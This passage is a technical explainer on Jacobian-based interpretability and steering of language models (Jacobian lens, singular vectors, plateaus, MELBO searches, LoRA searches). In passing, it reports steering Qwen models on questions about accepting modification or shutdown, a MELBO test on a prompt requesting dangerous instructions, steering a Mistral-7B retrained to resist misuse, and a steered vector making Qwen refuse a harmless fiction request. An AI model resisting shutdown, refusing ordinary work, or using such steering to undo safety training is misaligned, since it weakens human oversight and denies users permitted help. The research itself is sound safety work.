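Golden labels singular vectors with words after computing them, so the labels may fit poorly, whereas each lens vector belongs to a word from the start. Golden's "detached Jacobian" is a frozen linear version of the model, with one matrix for each token of a single prompt. Golden decomposes these matrices and looks up the tokens that best match each singular vector. For the prompt about the bridge out of Marin, the right singular vectors in Llama 3.2 3B match words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", along with some unrelated ones. The left singular vectors match possible next words, such as "most" and "one". The detached Jacobian is nearly exact on its own prompt, and the Jacobian lens gives up this exactness to get a matrix that applies to every prompt.

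### Which directions survive the averaging

A direction needs only a large effect to have a large singular value in a single Jacobian, but in an averaged Jacobian its effects must also agree across the Jacobians being averaged. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* makes this precise by splitting the effect of a unit vector v into three factors. Let K be the Jacobian for one context and one lag, where the lag is the number of positions between the push and where its effect is measured.

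- The magnitude is the average length of Kv over all contexts and lags.
- The lag coherence is the fraction of this length that remains after averaging Kv over the lags within each context. It is low if the effect keeps changing direction from one position to the next.
- The context coherence is the fraction of the remaining length that survives averaging over contexts. It is low if the same push does different things in different contexts.

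Both coherences lie between 0 and 1, and the product of the three factors is exactly the length of J_ℓv:

‖J_ℓv‖ = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

The largest singular value is the largest value this product can take. Each later singular vector maximises the product among directions orthogonal to the earlier ones. The formula holds for any collection of matrices, so no experiment could refute it, but it is useful for interpreting a large singular value of an averaged Jacobian.

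Consider a direction that makes a model more likely to answer "yes", unless the prompt has asked for opposite answers, in which case it makes "no" more likely. Its effects in the two contexts are both large, but they cancel. With two source coordinates and two contexts, the numbers might be:

| push of length 1 along | effect in context A | effect in context B | average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
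| first coordinate | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| second coordinate | (0, 5) | (0, −5) | (0, 0) |

In each context, the second coordinate is the top right singular vector, with a singular value of 5. In the average Jacobian, its singular value is 0, so the first coordinate is the top right singular vector, with a singular value of 3. The first coordinate has a magnitude of 3 and a context coherence of 1, and the second has a magnitude of 5 and a context coherence of 0.

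This calculation does not depend on how much the model's natural activations vary along either coordinate. If their variance is 1 along the first and 99 along the second, the only direction that survives averaging accounts for 1% of the variance. Swapping the two variances raises its share to 99% without changing the Jacobians. The paper uses a similar example to prove that the singular values of an averaged Jacobian do not determine how much variance their directions explain. The J-space can therefore have a large influence on the output even though it accounts for a small share of the variance.

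Averaging can also hide rare effects, even when they don't conflict. If a direction has an effect of length 50 in one context out of 1,000 and no effect in the rest, its average effect has length 0.05. Its context coherence is 1, because no two effects conflict, but its magnitude is small, because magnitude is an average over contexts. A behaviour that depends on a rare trigger could easily be lost this way, although lens readouts have shown revealing words in some models that researchers trained to misbehave.

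The experiments behind the theory use very small models. The researchers generated sequences from three hidden variables, each moving round a ring of states, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next token. They then varied one factor at a time:

- To vary the magnitude, they made some variables last longer than others, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 of continuing at each step. The singular vectors of the averaged Jacobian picked out the variables in order of persistence in every training run.
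- To vary the lag coherence, they made the variables rotate at different speeds. The slowest came first in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second.
- To vary the context coherence, they added a key token that reversed the meaning of some observations. The order again matched the prediction, but the results were noisier. The variable that should have had no context coherence had a good deal of it in the trained transformers.

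The theory therefore predicts order better than it predicts exact values. No comparable test exists for a full-sized language model, where nobody knows the hidden variables in advance.

The researchers compared individual and averaged Jacobians in four models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They took 768 Jacobians from each model, using contexts that covered news, code, poetry, recipes and several languages, and found that the average differed visibly from the individual Jacobians in both singular values and singular vectors. This can happen when each context strongly amplifies a few directions, but those directions vary between contexts. The average then amplifies all directions by similar amounts, so Wedin's theorem does not guarantee that its individual singular vectors are stable.

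The paper proposes an alternative to equal-weight averaging for effects that alternate from one position to the next. This method multiplies the effect at each lag by a factor that rotates at a chosen frequency, so effects alternating at that frequency add up instead of cancelling. In the toy task, changing the frequency brought out the variables that rotated at the matching speed. The researchers suggest this could help with fast-changing information such as syntax, but they have not tried it on a language model.

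### Steering with lens vectors

The proof that lens vectors are the steepest directions covers only very small pushes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tested much larger ones on 19 language models from five families, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers computed each Jacobian from 256 Wikipedia passages, then steered towards 300 words, one at a time, on 16 new passages. They added the vector at every position from the 16th onwards, scaled to the median length of the residual stream at that layer, so the push was about as long as the activation it changed.

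In 18 of the models, steering at about half depth ranked the chosen word first among 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words. The exception was Qwen3-8B, at 52%. Steering that model at 73% depth raised the figure to 98.7%, so its lens vectors may become effective in later layers.

A vector built to promote "dog" should promote "dog", so its effects on other words are a stronger test. To first order, steering towards one word should raise another in proportion to the dot product of their lens vectors, so "puppy" should rise more than "carburetor". The researchers removed the average shift for each steering word and each candidate, then compared the remaining shifts with this prediction. The rank correlation of 0.70 given earlier implies that first derivatives account for about half of the variation in the ranking of side effects. The rest comes from what the averaged derivative omits,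 including differences between contexts and the nonlinear response to large steering vectors.

The researchers also found that lens vectors carry over between models. They used 6,000 words to fit a rotation from one model's lens vectors to another's, then applied it to the vectors of 300 other words. At mid-depth, the transferred vectors put the right word first 95.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the receiving model's own vectors. This would be unlikely if lens vectors were mostly estimation noise. However, some of the agreement comes from the vocabulary matrices rather than the layers in between. On a scale where 1 means identical geometry, different model families score 0.78 in late layers with the Jacobian and 0.64 without it.

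All of these tests steer the model towards a word, a simple kind of behaviour. The Anthropic researchers tried to change intermediate steps of reasoning instead. In the question about the animal that spins webs, they swapped the activation's coefficients on the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer for the substituted concept in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that it altered the reasoning and did not just insert a new answer.

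A further experiment shows that directions with little variance can strongly affect a model's answers. The researchers asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They computed a vector for each concept from ordinary activations and split it into a J-space part, which accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. When the changes to the activations were of equal length, swapping the J-space parts of two concepts brought the new concept into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders.

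Some evidence also suggests that lens vectors are strongly amplified, the property that singular vectors maximise. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer responded up to about ten times as strongly to a lens vector as to a random vector of the same length. However, the researchers fed each vector to the MLP layer on its own, and the response may differ when the vector is part of a full activation.

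### Words, early layers and GPT-2

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect, and some concepts may have no suitable word. A list of words also does not show how they relate. When the Anthropic researchers swapped number words, the answers often did not change. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its number directions may not match the tokens. In some layers, MLPs amplified certain autoencoder features even more than lens vectors, which the researchers take as a sign that lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses. They have derived vectors for longer phrases but expect these can be improved.

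This is a serious restriction for a search that starts without a named behaviour, because the behaviour of interest may not correspond to any word. Singular vectors can point anywhere in the residual stream, but the researcher has to work out what they do.

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, lens readouts are mostly noise. The lens vectors there occupy a small part of the residual stream, so vectors for different words are hard to tell apart. One would expect this if a few singular values were much larger than the rest, because every lens vector would then be a mixture of the same few singular vectors. Either the lens fails at these depths, or the early layers contain little that the model could put into words.

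An experiment that did not use the lens gives some support to the second explanation. The Anthropic researchers blended the input vectors of two country names and inserted the blend into ordinary sentences. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the way through the model onward, it switched abruptly. Something in the model changes at about the depth where readouts become clear, but the earlier layers could still hold information that the lens misses. This matters for steering because layer 10 of 32, a common source layer for singular vectors, would fall within the noisy range if other models follow the same pattern.

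An independent attempt to reproduce the lens's advantage failed on GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019. The experimenter measured how highly each lens ranked the model's most likely next token. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It was also worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which is more damaging because its average includes effects on later positions. The first Jacobians came from only 30 text sequences, but using 150 hardly changed the result. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the median rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, still far behind the logit lens.

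Predicting the next token is not the lens's main purpose, though. In Claude, too, its top words rarely match the next token until the last few layers, and the most informative readouts are often words the model never writes. GPT-2 also suits the logit lens unusually well. Small size alone probably doesn't explain the failure, because lens vectors successfully steered a model with 410 million parameters, and GPT-2 medium has 355 million. The GPT-2 experiments did not test steering or look for unspoken intermediate steps like the spider, so it is still unknown whether the lens works for either purpose on those models.

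## Where first derivatives mislead

Even an exact Jacobian, computed on unlimited prompts, can have singular vectors that miss the directions a model uses. Singular vectors must be orthogonal and limited in number, while the model's directions may not be. When singular values are nearly equal, the corresponding vectors are also poorly determined. Finally, a derivative at zero perturbation gives little or no information about parts of the network that respond only to larger perturbations.

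### Two inputs at 60 degrees

Suppose a model reads two features at the source layer, along the unit vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.87), which meet at 60 degrees. Each feature drives its own output at the target layer, and the two outputs are at right angles. If a push θ has the dot product x with a feature's input direction, that feature's output changes by

f(x) = 0.1x + 10 max(0, x − 0.9)

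The term 0.1x represents a weak response to any push. The other term stays at zero until x reaches 0.9, then rises steeply.

Tiny pushes leave both gates closed, so the Jacobian contains only the weak response. Its rows are (0.1, 0) and (0.05, 0.087). Per unit of length, a tiny push along a changes the first output by 0.1 and, because a and b overlap, the second by 0.05, for a total change of length 0.112. A push along the bisector of a and b, (0.87, 0.5), changes both outputs by 0.087, for a total of 0.122. The bisector is therefore the top right singular vector, although it is neither of the model's features. The other right singular vector is perpendicular to it, at (0.5, −0.87), and has a singular value of 0.071. A push along it raises the first output and lowers the second.

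A second model could have the same Jacobian even though its features actually lie along the bisector and its perpendicular, with strengths of 0.122 and 0.071 and with output directions rotated by 45 degrees. The two models respond in the same way to every tiny push, so no calculation on the matrix can tell them apart. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. The singular value decomposition always gives the second model's features, because it returns only orthogonal directions. Tensor decomposition, which uses second derivatives, can sometimes recover features that overlap.

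Even a small overlap between two features can mix them in the top singular vector. If two equally strong features are 89 degrees apart and produce perpendicular outputs, the top singular vector is their bisector, 44.5 degrees from each. The decomposition works better when one feature is much stronger, because the top singular vector then lies close to it.

### More features than dimensions

Many researchers think that language models represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. This works if only a few features are active at once, so that overlapping directions seldom interfere. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, point out that the evidence for superposition is indirect and comes mainly from the success of sparse autoencoders.

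If superposition is common, a stream 4,096 wide holds more features than the 4,096 singular vectors can represent individually. This limit may not matter much in a search over a handful of prompts, to which most features are irrelevant. But crowding also affects the vectors that the decomposition returns. Suppose the example had a third feature, along (−0.5, 0.87), with its own perpendicular output. The three input directions would then lie in one plane, 60 degrees apart, and a tiny push in any direction in that plane would change the target at the same rate, 0.122 per unit of push. The two singular values would be equal, so any perpendicular pair of vectors in the plane would be a valid answer, regardless of where the three features point.

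Jacobians of real models fall between these extremes. *Power Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3 models with right singular vectors and found that the singular values are nearly equal beyond about the fifth, which makes the later vectors noisy. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) found that a few large singular values dominate each single-layer Jacobian in Gemma 2 2B, with similar profiles across samples. The first few singular vectors may therefore be well determined even where the rest are not.

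The useful vectors are not always among the first few. *Power Steering* tried 12 vectors on questions about whether Qwen3-14B would accept being modified or shut down, and selected number 9 for further tests because of the size and regularity of its effect. In a survey of layer pairs in Qwen3-8B, lower-ranked vectors sometimes changed the model's output probabilities more than the top one did.

### Gates that are still closed

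The two-feature example has so far involved only tiny pushes. At a steering norm of 1, the ranking of the directions changes:

| direction of the push | change per unit of a tiny push | change at length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| bisector (top singular vector) | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| perpendicular (second singular vector) | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| a (one of the features) | 0.112 | 1.10 |

A push of length 1 along *a* gives x = 1 for the first feature. This is above the threshold of 0.9, so the gate contributes 10 × 0.1 = 1 and the output changes by 1.1. The same push along the bisector, which is the top singular vector, gives x = 0.87 for both features and opens neither gate. The feature direction therefore has nine times the effect of the top singular vector. All four steering vectors from the decomposition, counting both signs, leave both gates closed.

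The bisector opens both gates at a steering norm of 1.04, and beyond a norm of about 1.64 it changes the target more than *a* does. But it then activates both features at once, so the steered text would show a mixture of two behaviours.

Without the 0.1x term, no push shorter than 0.9 has any effect, so derivatives of every order vanish at zero. Every direction then has the same singular value, zero, and a search based on those derivatives would find nothing.

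Gates in real models are smooth, so their derivatives do not vanish completely, but they can be misleading. The slope of Swish is about 1.03 at an input of 5 and about −0.03 at −5. It is negative at −5 because Swish falls slightly before it rises. To first order, a push that would eventually open a gate at −5 therefore appears to have a small effect in the wrong direction. This matters especially when searching for latent behaviours, because a behaviour that the model does not show on a prompt may well depend on gates that are closed on that prompt.

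Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, observed a similar pattern in GPT-2 Large. They took two texts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved the activation at that token from one text's value to the other's. For some pairs, the model's output changed at a fairly even rate. For others, it hardly changed at first, then switched abruptly to something like the second text's output, and hardly changed after that. They call the flat stretches plateaus. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs fixed, but holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The MLP Jacobians were also small on the plateaus and large at the switch, so a derivative taken on a plateau greatly underestimates how much the output changes further along the path.

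The plateaus became flatter and the switches sharper as more layers separated the push from the measurement. A ten-layer gap filters out pushes whose effects fade, but it also makes a derivative at the unsteered activation less informative about larger pushes.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) ran similar experiments and found that the path between two prompts usually crosses only one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of neuron gates change sign along it. Each switch is therefore not just a single neuron turning on. The boundaries are absent from untrained models and grow sharper with training and with model size, so models seem to learn them. If the trend with size continues, first derivatives could become less reliable in larger models.

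*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* argues that transformer layers are close enough to linear to be steered with standard linear control methods. But it uses a separate linear approximation for each layer. Small departures from linearity can add up over ten layers, so the paper's conclusion is compatible with plateaus that sharpen with depth.

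Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether a mixture of two features can have less effect than either feature alone, as in the two-feature example. They rotated an activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how much the activation at the second-to-last layer changed. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which this change passed a threshold, using the median over 30 short prompts. They then did the same for mixtures of two directions.

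If the effect of a push depended only on a quadratic measure of its size, such as ‖Jv‖², the recorded angles, suitably plotted, would trace an ellipse, however nonlinear the response was otherwise. The researchers fitted a more general curve with an exponent p, where p = 2 gives an ellipse and a larger p means mixtures need a larger push than pure directions. A quadratic measure also has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the stream has dimensions, so it cannot single out the larger number of features that superposition requires.

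For directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", p was about 2.3 across six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found that p was above 2 for MELBO vectors and sparse autoencoder features, though smaller than for the contrasting prompts. It was about 2 for random directions and for principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In a toy model with known features, p was above 2 for the true features and fell towards 2 as the test directions rotated away from them.

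First derivatives miss a real effect in these models, but the effect is weaker than the two-feature example suggests. When two perpendicular directions are equally sensitive, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture of them needs a push about 5% larger than either direction alone. With perfectly sharp gates, the push would need to be 41% larger.

### An early test with the Hessian

When Mack and Turner published MELBO in 2024, a reader asked in the comments whether the first singular vector of the Jacobian would work as well as their gradient-based search. Mack had not tried it, but in a related experiment he had computed the leading eigenvectors of the MELBO objective's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives) near θ = 0. He used the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model and a single prompt that asked for dangerous instructions. The first few eigenvectors did nothing interesting at any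 steering norm, and Mack concluded that the full search was probably necessary.

Although the test used second derivatives, it was in fact a test of the Jacobian's singular vectors. The objective takes the length of the change at each token, raises it to the power p and adds up over the tokens of a prompt. It then raises the total to the power 1/q and adds up over prompts. (This p is unrelated to the exponent in the previous experiment.) Mack used p = 2 and q = 1, which makes the objective a plain sum of squared lengths:

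F(θ) = Σ ‖Δₖ(θ)‖²

Here k runs over every token of every prompt, and Δₖ is the change at that token, before any averaging. Each Δₖ is zero at θ = 0, so for small pushes Δₖ(θ) ≈ Jₖθ, where Jₖ is its Jacobian. Therefore

F(θ) ≈ θᵀ(Σ JₖᵀJₖ)θ

with an error of third order in θ. The Hessian at zero is twice the matrix in brackets, or 2JᵀJ if J is the tall matrix made by stacking all the Jₖ. Second derivatives of Δₖ do not appear, because they are multiplied by Δₖ(0), which is zero. The eigenvectors of 2JᵀJ are the right singular vectors of J. Nobody in the discussion wrote out this derivation, but the reader who had asked the question came to the same conclusion.

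The objective's Hessian at zero depends on the exponents p and q. With p = 4 and q = 1, the objective is a sum of fourth powers, so its Hessian at zero is the zero matrix. With p = q = 2, the objective for small pushes is a sum of unsquared lengths, which has a sharp point at zero and generally no Hessian there.

Mack's experiment is a negative result for the first few singular vectors of a stacked Jacobian. It used one small model, one prompt and an informal judgement of the output. Closed gates could explain the result, but so could nearly equal singular values or a useful vector beyond those first few.

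In later, more encouraging results on Qwen3-14B, first derivatives captured much of what MELBO's finite-size search found. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, 2026) compared right singular vectors with MELBO vectors on seven sets of questions about advanced AI risks. The two methods performed about equally well when measured by the model's preference between answers, but MELBO had a modest advantage when another model judged the steered model's text. *Power Steering*, a longer account of the same line of work, found that the two sets of vectors overlap more than chance would predict.

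*Power Steering* worked well on prompts where the model has to choose between competing responses, such as complying and refusing. On prompts that asked for stories or code, it mostly changed style and formatting. This would make sense if the model is close to a boundary in the first case and on a plateau in the second, but nobody has measured this. In one exception, a low-ranked vector sometimes made Qwen3-8B refuse to write a fictional letter from a lighthouse keeper, a request it normally accepts.

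### The Local Interaction Basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried more systematically to find meaningful directions with Jacobians. They wanted new coordinates for a network's activations in which each coordinate is a feature that interacts with only a few features in the next layer.

The method first finds the principal components of the activations at each layer, discards those with almost no variance, and rescales the rest to have equal variance. Working backwards from the last layer, it then computes the Jacobian from each layer to the next on many inputs, stacks these Jacobians, and takes the right singular vectors. This removes directions with no influence on the next layer. Because of the rescaling, a direction ranks highly only if ordinary activations vary along it and the next layer responds to that variation. The singular vectors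 are orthogonal in the rescaled coordinates and need not be in the original stream, but the method still cannot return more features than the stream has dimensions.

The method had some success on small networks. In a network trained to classify small images, it found a single direction at each layer that separated animals from vehicles, while principal components spread the distinction over several. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct category raised the network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the researchers had interpreted the direction correctly. In five transformers trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113), the method returned fewer irrelevant directions than principal components did, but its directions were not clearly easier to interpret.

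On GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text. A random sample of the others had no clear meaning, and principal components gave very similar results. With either method, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions between features before the model's prediction loss rose by 0.1, and the new method was only slightly and inconsistently better. It reduced interactions more consistently in TinyStories-1M, a one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method does not work for language models in its current form, and they suspect the limit on the number of features is the cause.

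Another possible cause, which Mack later pointed out, is that the method uses Jacobians across a single step of the network rather than a deep slice. Such Jacobians give full weight to effects that later layers would erase. But one of the paper's authors replied that they had also tried Jacobians from each layer to the final layer, and this "didn't change the results much". With those Jacobians, for example, one of the modular addition models needed 131 interactions across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP layer to keep its accuracy, compared with 133 and 82 for the original method.

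The reply weakens Mack's explanation but does not rule it out. The researchers tested the final-layer version only on a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition and on TinyStories-1M, which has eight layers and a residual stream only 64 wide. They did not report results for GPT-2 small, where the original method failed most clearly. A shallow slice could still have contributed to that failure, although depth alone did not improve the results on TinyStories-1M.

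Bushnaq and colleagues judged directions in language models by the texts that activated them and by how sparsely they interacted, and did not add them as steering vectors. A direction with no clear meaning on ordinary text could still change behaviour coherently when added to the model's activations. Their negative result is therefore evidence against using singular vectors to catalogue a model's everyday features, but weaker evidence against using them to find latent behaviours.

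## Searching with pushes of finite size

A gate that stays closed for tiny pushes contributes almost nothing to the Jacobian. One way to find such gates is to search with pushes large enough to open them. Mack and Turner did this in April 2024 by fixing the steering norm R and using gradient ascent to look for the direction in which a vector of that length changes the target layer most.

### The objective

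Let Δᵢₖ(θ) be the change in the target-layer activation at token k of prompt i when θ is added at the source layer. The search solves

maximise F(θ) = Σᵢ ( Σₖ ‖Δᵢₖ(θ)‖ᵖ )^(1/q), with ‖θ‖ = R

Mack and Turner usually included every token, but sometimes only the last few, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

The exponent p controls how much the search favours changes concentrated on a few tokens. Suppose one vector changes two tokens by 3 each, and another changes them by 4 and 1. With p = 2 and q = 1, the first vector scores higher, 18 to 17. With p = 4, the second scores higher, 257 to 162. Mack and Turner recommend a p of 2 or 4. With larger values, their vectors tended either to do nothing or to produce gibberish, with no usable length in between.

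The exponent q controls how much a single responsive prompt can dominate the score. With p = 2 and two prompts of one token each, a vector that changes the first prompt by 5 and the second by 0 scores 25 when q = 1, and a vector that changes both by 3 scores 18. When q = 2, the scores are 5 and 6, so the more consistent vector scores higher. Mack and Turner set q to either 1 or p.

With one prompt, q doesn't change which vector is best, but it affects how easily gradient ascent gets started. A random starting vector barely changes the target layer, so with a large p the objective is almost flat there. If a single token changes by 0.1, the fourth power of that change has a slope of 0.004. Setting q = p raises the slope to 1.

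### One vector at a time

The search for each vector goes roughly as follows:

1. Start from a random vector of length R, at right angles to all the vectors found so far.
2. Run the model with this vector added, compute F, and get its gradient from a backward pass.
3. Move the vector along the gradient, remove any component along the earlier vectors, and rescale the result to length R.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until F stops rising, which can take between 100 and 1,000 steps. Then start on the next vector.

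Mack and Turner suggest layer 8 as the source and the eighth layer from the end as the target (layers 8 and 24 in a 32-layer model). They used AMSGrad, a variant of the Adam optimiser, because Adam oscillated at larger values of R.

Gradient ascent finds only a local maximum, and the starting point determines which one. In the previous section's two-feature example with R = 1, slightly fewer than half of all starting directions lead to one of the features. The rest lead to the bisector or its opposite, where both gates stay closed. Mack and Turner hoped to use this dependence to find different behaviours from different starting points.

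The orthogonality requirement stops the search from returning the same vector twice. It proved especially useful for getting varied vectors from larger models, such as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. However, it brings back a limit of the singular value decomposition, because features that overlap can't all be returned exactly. In the two-feature example, once the search has found one feature, a push of length 1 at right angles to it is too short to open the other feature's gate.

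The requirement also means that the searches must run one after another. At 100 to 1,000 steps each, finding 32 vectors takes 3,200 to 32,000 backward passes, while computing the full Jacobian of a stream 4,096 wide takes 4,096. Ayyub and Strand estimate that finding the top few singular vectors by power iteration takes roughly 15 forward passes per pair of layers.

### The limit of small R

When p = 2, q = 1 and R is small, the search again finds the right singular vectors vᵢ of the stacked Jacobian J, in descending order of their singular values αᵢ. As the previous section showed, F(θ) ≈ θᵀJᵀJθ for small pushes, and among vectors of length R this is largest at Rv₁ and −Rv₁. The next search must be orthogonal to v₁, so it finds v₂, and so on. This is why *Power Steering* describes the right singular vectors as the solution to a linearised version of the MELBO objective. With a single prompt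 and p = 2, the result holds for any q. With p = 4, the best direction for small pushes is generally not a singular vector, even on one prompt.

A gradient step of size η multiplies the component of θ along each vᵢ by 1 + 2ηαᵢ² before rescaling, so with very large steps the algorithm becomes power iteration.

If the largest singular value is distinct, the only local maxima of the approximate objective are Rv₁ and −Rv₁, because at any other singular vector, tilting towards v₁ increases F. So without the orthogonality requirement, almost every random start would lead to the same direction. If searches at a larger R end in different places, the difference must come from the nonlinear part of the model's response.

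### How long the push should be

Mack and Turner used trial and error to find a length R at which the push has an effect without making the model produce gibberish. They suggest values between 0.1 and 10.

The plateaus described in the previous section help explain the lower limit, because a vector has to be long enough to reach a plateau's edge. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper*, suggest that the regions on either side of such an edge may correspond to different meanings. If so, crossing the edge could change the subject of a reply and not just its wording.

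Mack and Turner expect longer vectors within the usable range to bring out more varied but less meaningful behaviours. They therefore recommend a small R and many searches when computing time is plentiful. This advice comes from their theory, not from a comparison of different norms.

The right length also depends on the layer. *Power Steering* used vectors of length 10 in most of its experiments on Qwen3-8B, where the typical length of an MLP layer's output is 5–15 in early layers and 100–700 in late ones. A vector of length 10 was about as long as the MLP output in early layers, where it made the text incoherent, but only 1% to 10% as long in late layers, where it had little effect. Setting the length to 0.35 times that of the residual stream at the source layer fixed both problems, except that some vectors in very early layers still produced incoherent text.

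### Comparisons with random vectors

It isn't obvious that a search for large changes should produce fluent text. Mack and Turner attribute the fluency to noise stability, the tendency of deep networks to damp most perturbations as they pass through the layers. On this view, the few directions that survive are the important ones. Researchers had measured this damping in image classifiers in 2018.

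A reader of their post objected that random vectors might work just as well if they were somewhat longer. Mack and Turner's impression was that random vectors of any length never gave fluent text that differed meaningfully from the usual reply. A rough calculation suggests why. In a stream 4,096 wide, a random vector of length 1 typically has a dot product of about 1/64 with any given direction. A random vector would therefore have to be about 64 times as long as a vector pointing straight at a feature to push equally far along it, and almost all of the extra length would go in unrelated directions.

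*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) also found that random vectors have little effect on GPT-2 XL. The researchers gave their random vectors the same length as a steering vector computed from the words "Anger" and "Calm". Even at ten times this length, the random vectors left the output about as coherent as before, though they shifted it noticeably. But a vector computed from random text disrupted the model's writing at the original length. So a vector can have an unusually large effect for its length without bringing out any coherent behaviour.

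More careful measurements show that the results depend heavily on the choice of random directions. Apollo Research's *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* reported that pushes towards a feature change the model's output at shorter lengths than random pushes do. Lee (2024) then pointed out that the directions in the random baseline involved subtracting the original activation, so moving along them also removed some of what the model had already computed. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) corrected this and found that sparse autoencoder features had more effect than the new baseline in some cases and less in others, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many features it used at once.

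Mack and Turner's own comparison is much less formal, although they published examples of text steered by random vectors for others to check. One weakness is that they compared the random vectors with learned vectors they had already picked out as interesting. In their experiment on Qwen-14B-Chat, most of the 32 learned vectors only changed the wording of the model's normal reply, as random vectors typically do. A fairer test would have people rate equal numbers of learned and random vectors without knowing which were which.

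Still, the fluent results are worth taking seriously because the MELBO objective contains no target text. It rewards only the size of a change at an intermediate layer, so any coherent behaviour that appears is a side effect of the search. By contrast, optimising a network's input to make it produce a particular fact can succeed even when the network is untrained, so success is little evidence of what the network knows.

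### Setting R by measurement

Mack later proposed a rule for choosing R without reading any steered text. The idea is to increase the push until the model's response departs from the Jacobian's prediction by a set amount. One draws random directions v₁, v₂, … of length 1 (these are not the singular vectors) and computes

E(R) = Σⱼ ‖Δ(Rvⱼ) − R·Jvⱼ‖²

The first term is the measured change in the slice map, and the second is the prediction from its Jacobian. A standard root-finding routine then solves E(R) = λ for R, where λ is a constant that Mack set to 0.5.

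The rule rests on two arguments, one about the search and one about steering. If R is too small, the Jacobian dominates and the search has trouble separating overlapping features. If R is too large, the result depends on very high derivatives, which are likely to be noisy. The steering argument draws on theories of superposition, according to which a network computes by taking the dot product of its state with some direction and passing the result through a nonlinear gate that removes interference from other features. Meaningful computation should then happen at the lengths where the response stops being linear. Mack also assumed that this length is about the same for all important directions, so that one value of R would suit both search and steering.

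That last assumption is questionable because the rule measures nonlinearity along random directions. According to the noise-stability argument, these directions matter least. The model's response along them may also stop being linear at a different push length than its response along feature directions.

R is not very sensitive to the exact value of λ. For moderately small R, the gap between the measured change and the linear prediction comes mainly from second derivatives and grows as R². E therefore grows as R⁴, and making λ sixteen times as large only doubles R. A bigger concern is that E is a plain sum, so it grows with the number of random directions and the overall scale of the activations. Dividing E by the squared length of the linear predictions would make λ easier to compare between models.

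λ = 0.5 worked for several models with about seven billion parameters, always with ten layers between source and target. It also gave similar results on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with twice as many layers. The finding, which Mack called preliminary, shows that 0.5 is workable but not that it is better than other values.

The rule failed in one reported case, on a version of Mistral-7B that its developers had retrained to resist misuse. It gave an R of 0.21, and vectors of that length had no meaningful effect on the text. Mack kept the directions found at this length but made the vectors four times as long for steering, and they then changed the model's behaviour. If second derivatives still dominated at the new length, E would have been about 256 times the intended value. At least for this model, finding a direction and steering with it worked best at different lengths.

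### Searching over weights

A steering vector adds the same push at every token, but some behaviours may need different pushes at different tokens. Mack and Turner therefore tried the same objective on changes to the model's weights. They used a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a product of two narrow matrices to an existing weight matrix. They changed the matrix W that writes the MLP output at the source layer:

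W′ = W + R·BAᵀ

The columns of A and B have length 1. If A has a single column a, B has a single column b, and the neurons' activations at some token are h, the adapter adds R(a·h)b to the residual stream. This push is always a multiple of b, but its size and sign depend on h. With more columns, its direction can also vary from token to token.

As with steering vectors, some intermediate value of R often gave interpretable results. One adapter, trained on a single arithmetic question, made a small Qwen model answer in Portuguese. The model also answered other arithmetic questions in Portuguese, but its reasoning went wrong in a different way each time. Asked to multiply 10 by 10, it added 8 and 9 and answered 17. Asked to multiply 3 by 8, it used a false formula and answered −24.

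Mack and Turner's preliminary impression was that adapters generalise less coherently than steering vectors, which did not surprise them because adapters are more flexible. In a model with four times as many neurons as stream dimensions, even a one-column adapter has five times as many adjustable numbers as a steering vector, so the search has more ways to exploit the details of one prompt. As one remedy, they suggested training on several prompts and rewarding changes that point in the same direction on all of them.

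A later search also used LoRAs but measured changes in the model's output instead of its intermediate activations. It trained 20 LoRAs on Qwen1.5-14B, each modifying all 48 layers. The training objective rewarded each LoRA for moving the model's next-token probabilities away from those of the original model. At first this produced gibberish, because the easiest way to differ from the original is to spread probability over many unlikely tokens. Adding a second term that rewarded the model for being confident in the tokens it chose prevented this. The term served much the same purpose as the limit on R in the MELBO search.

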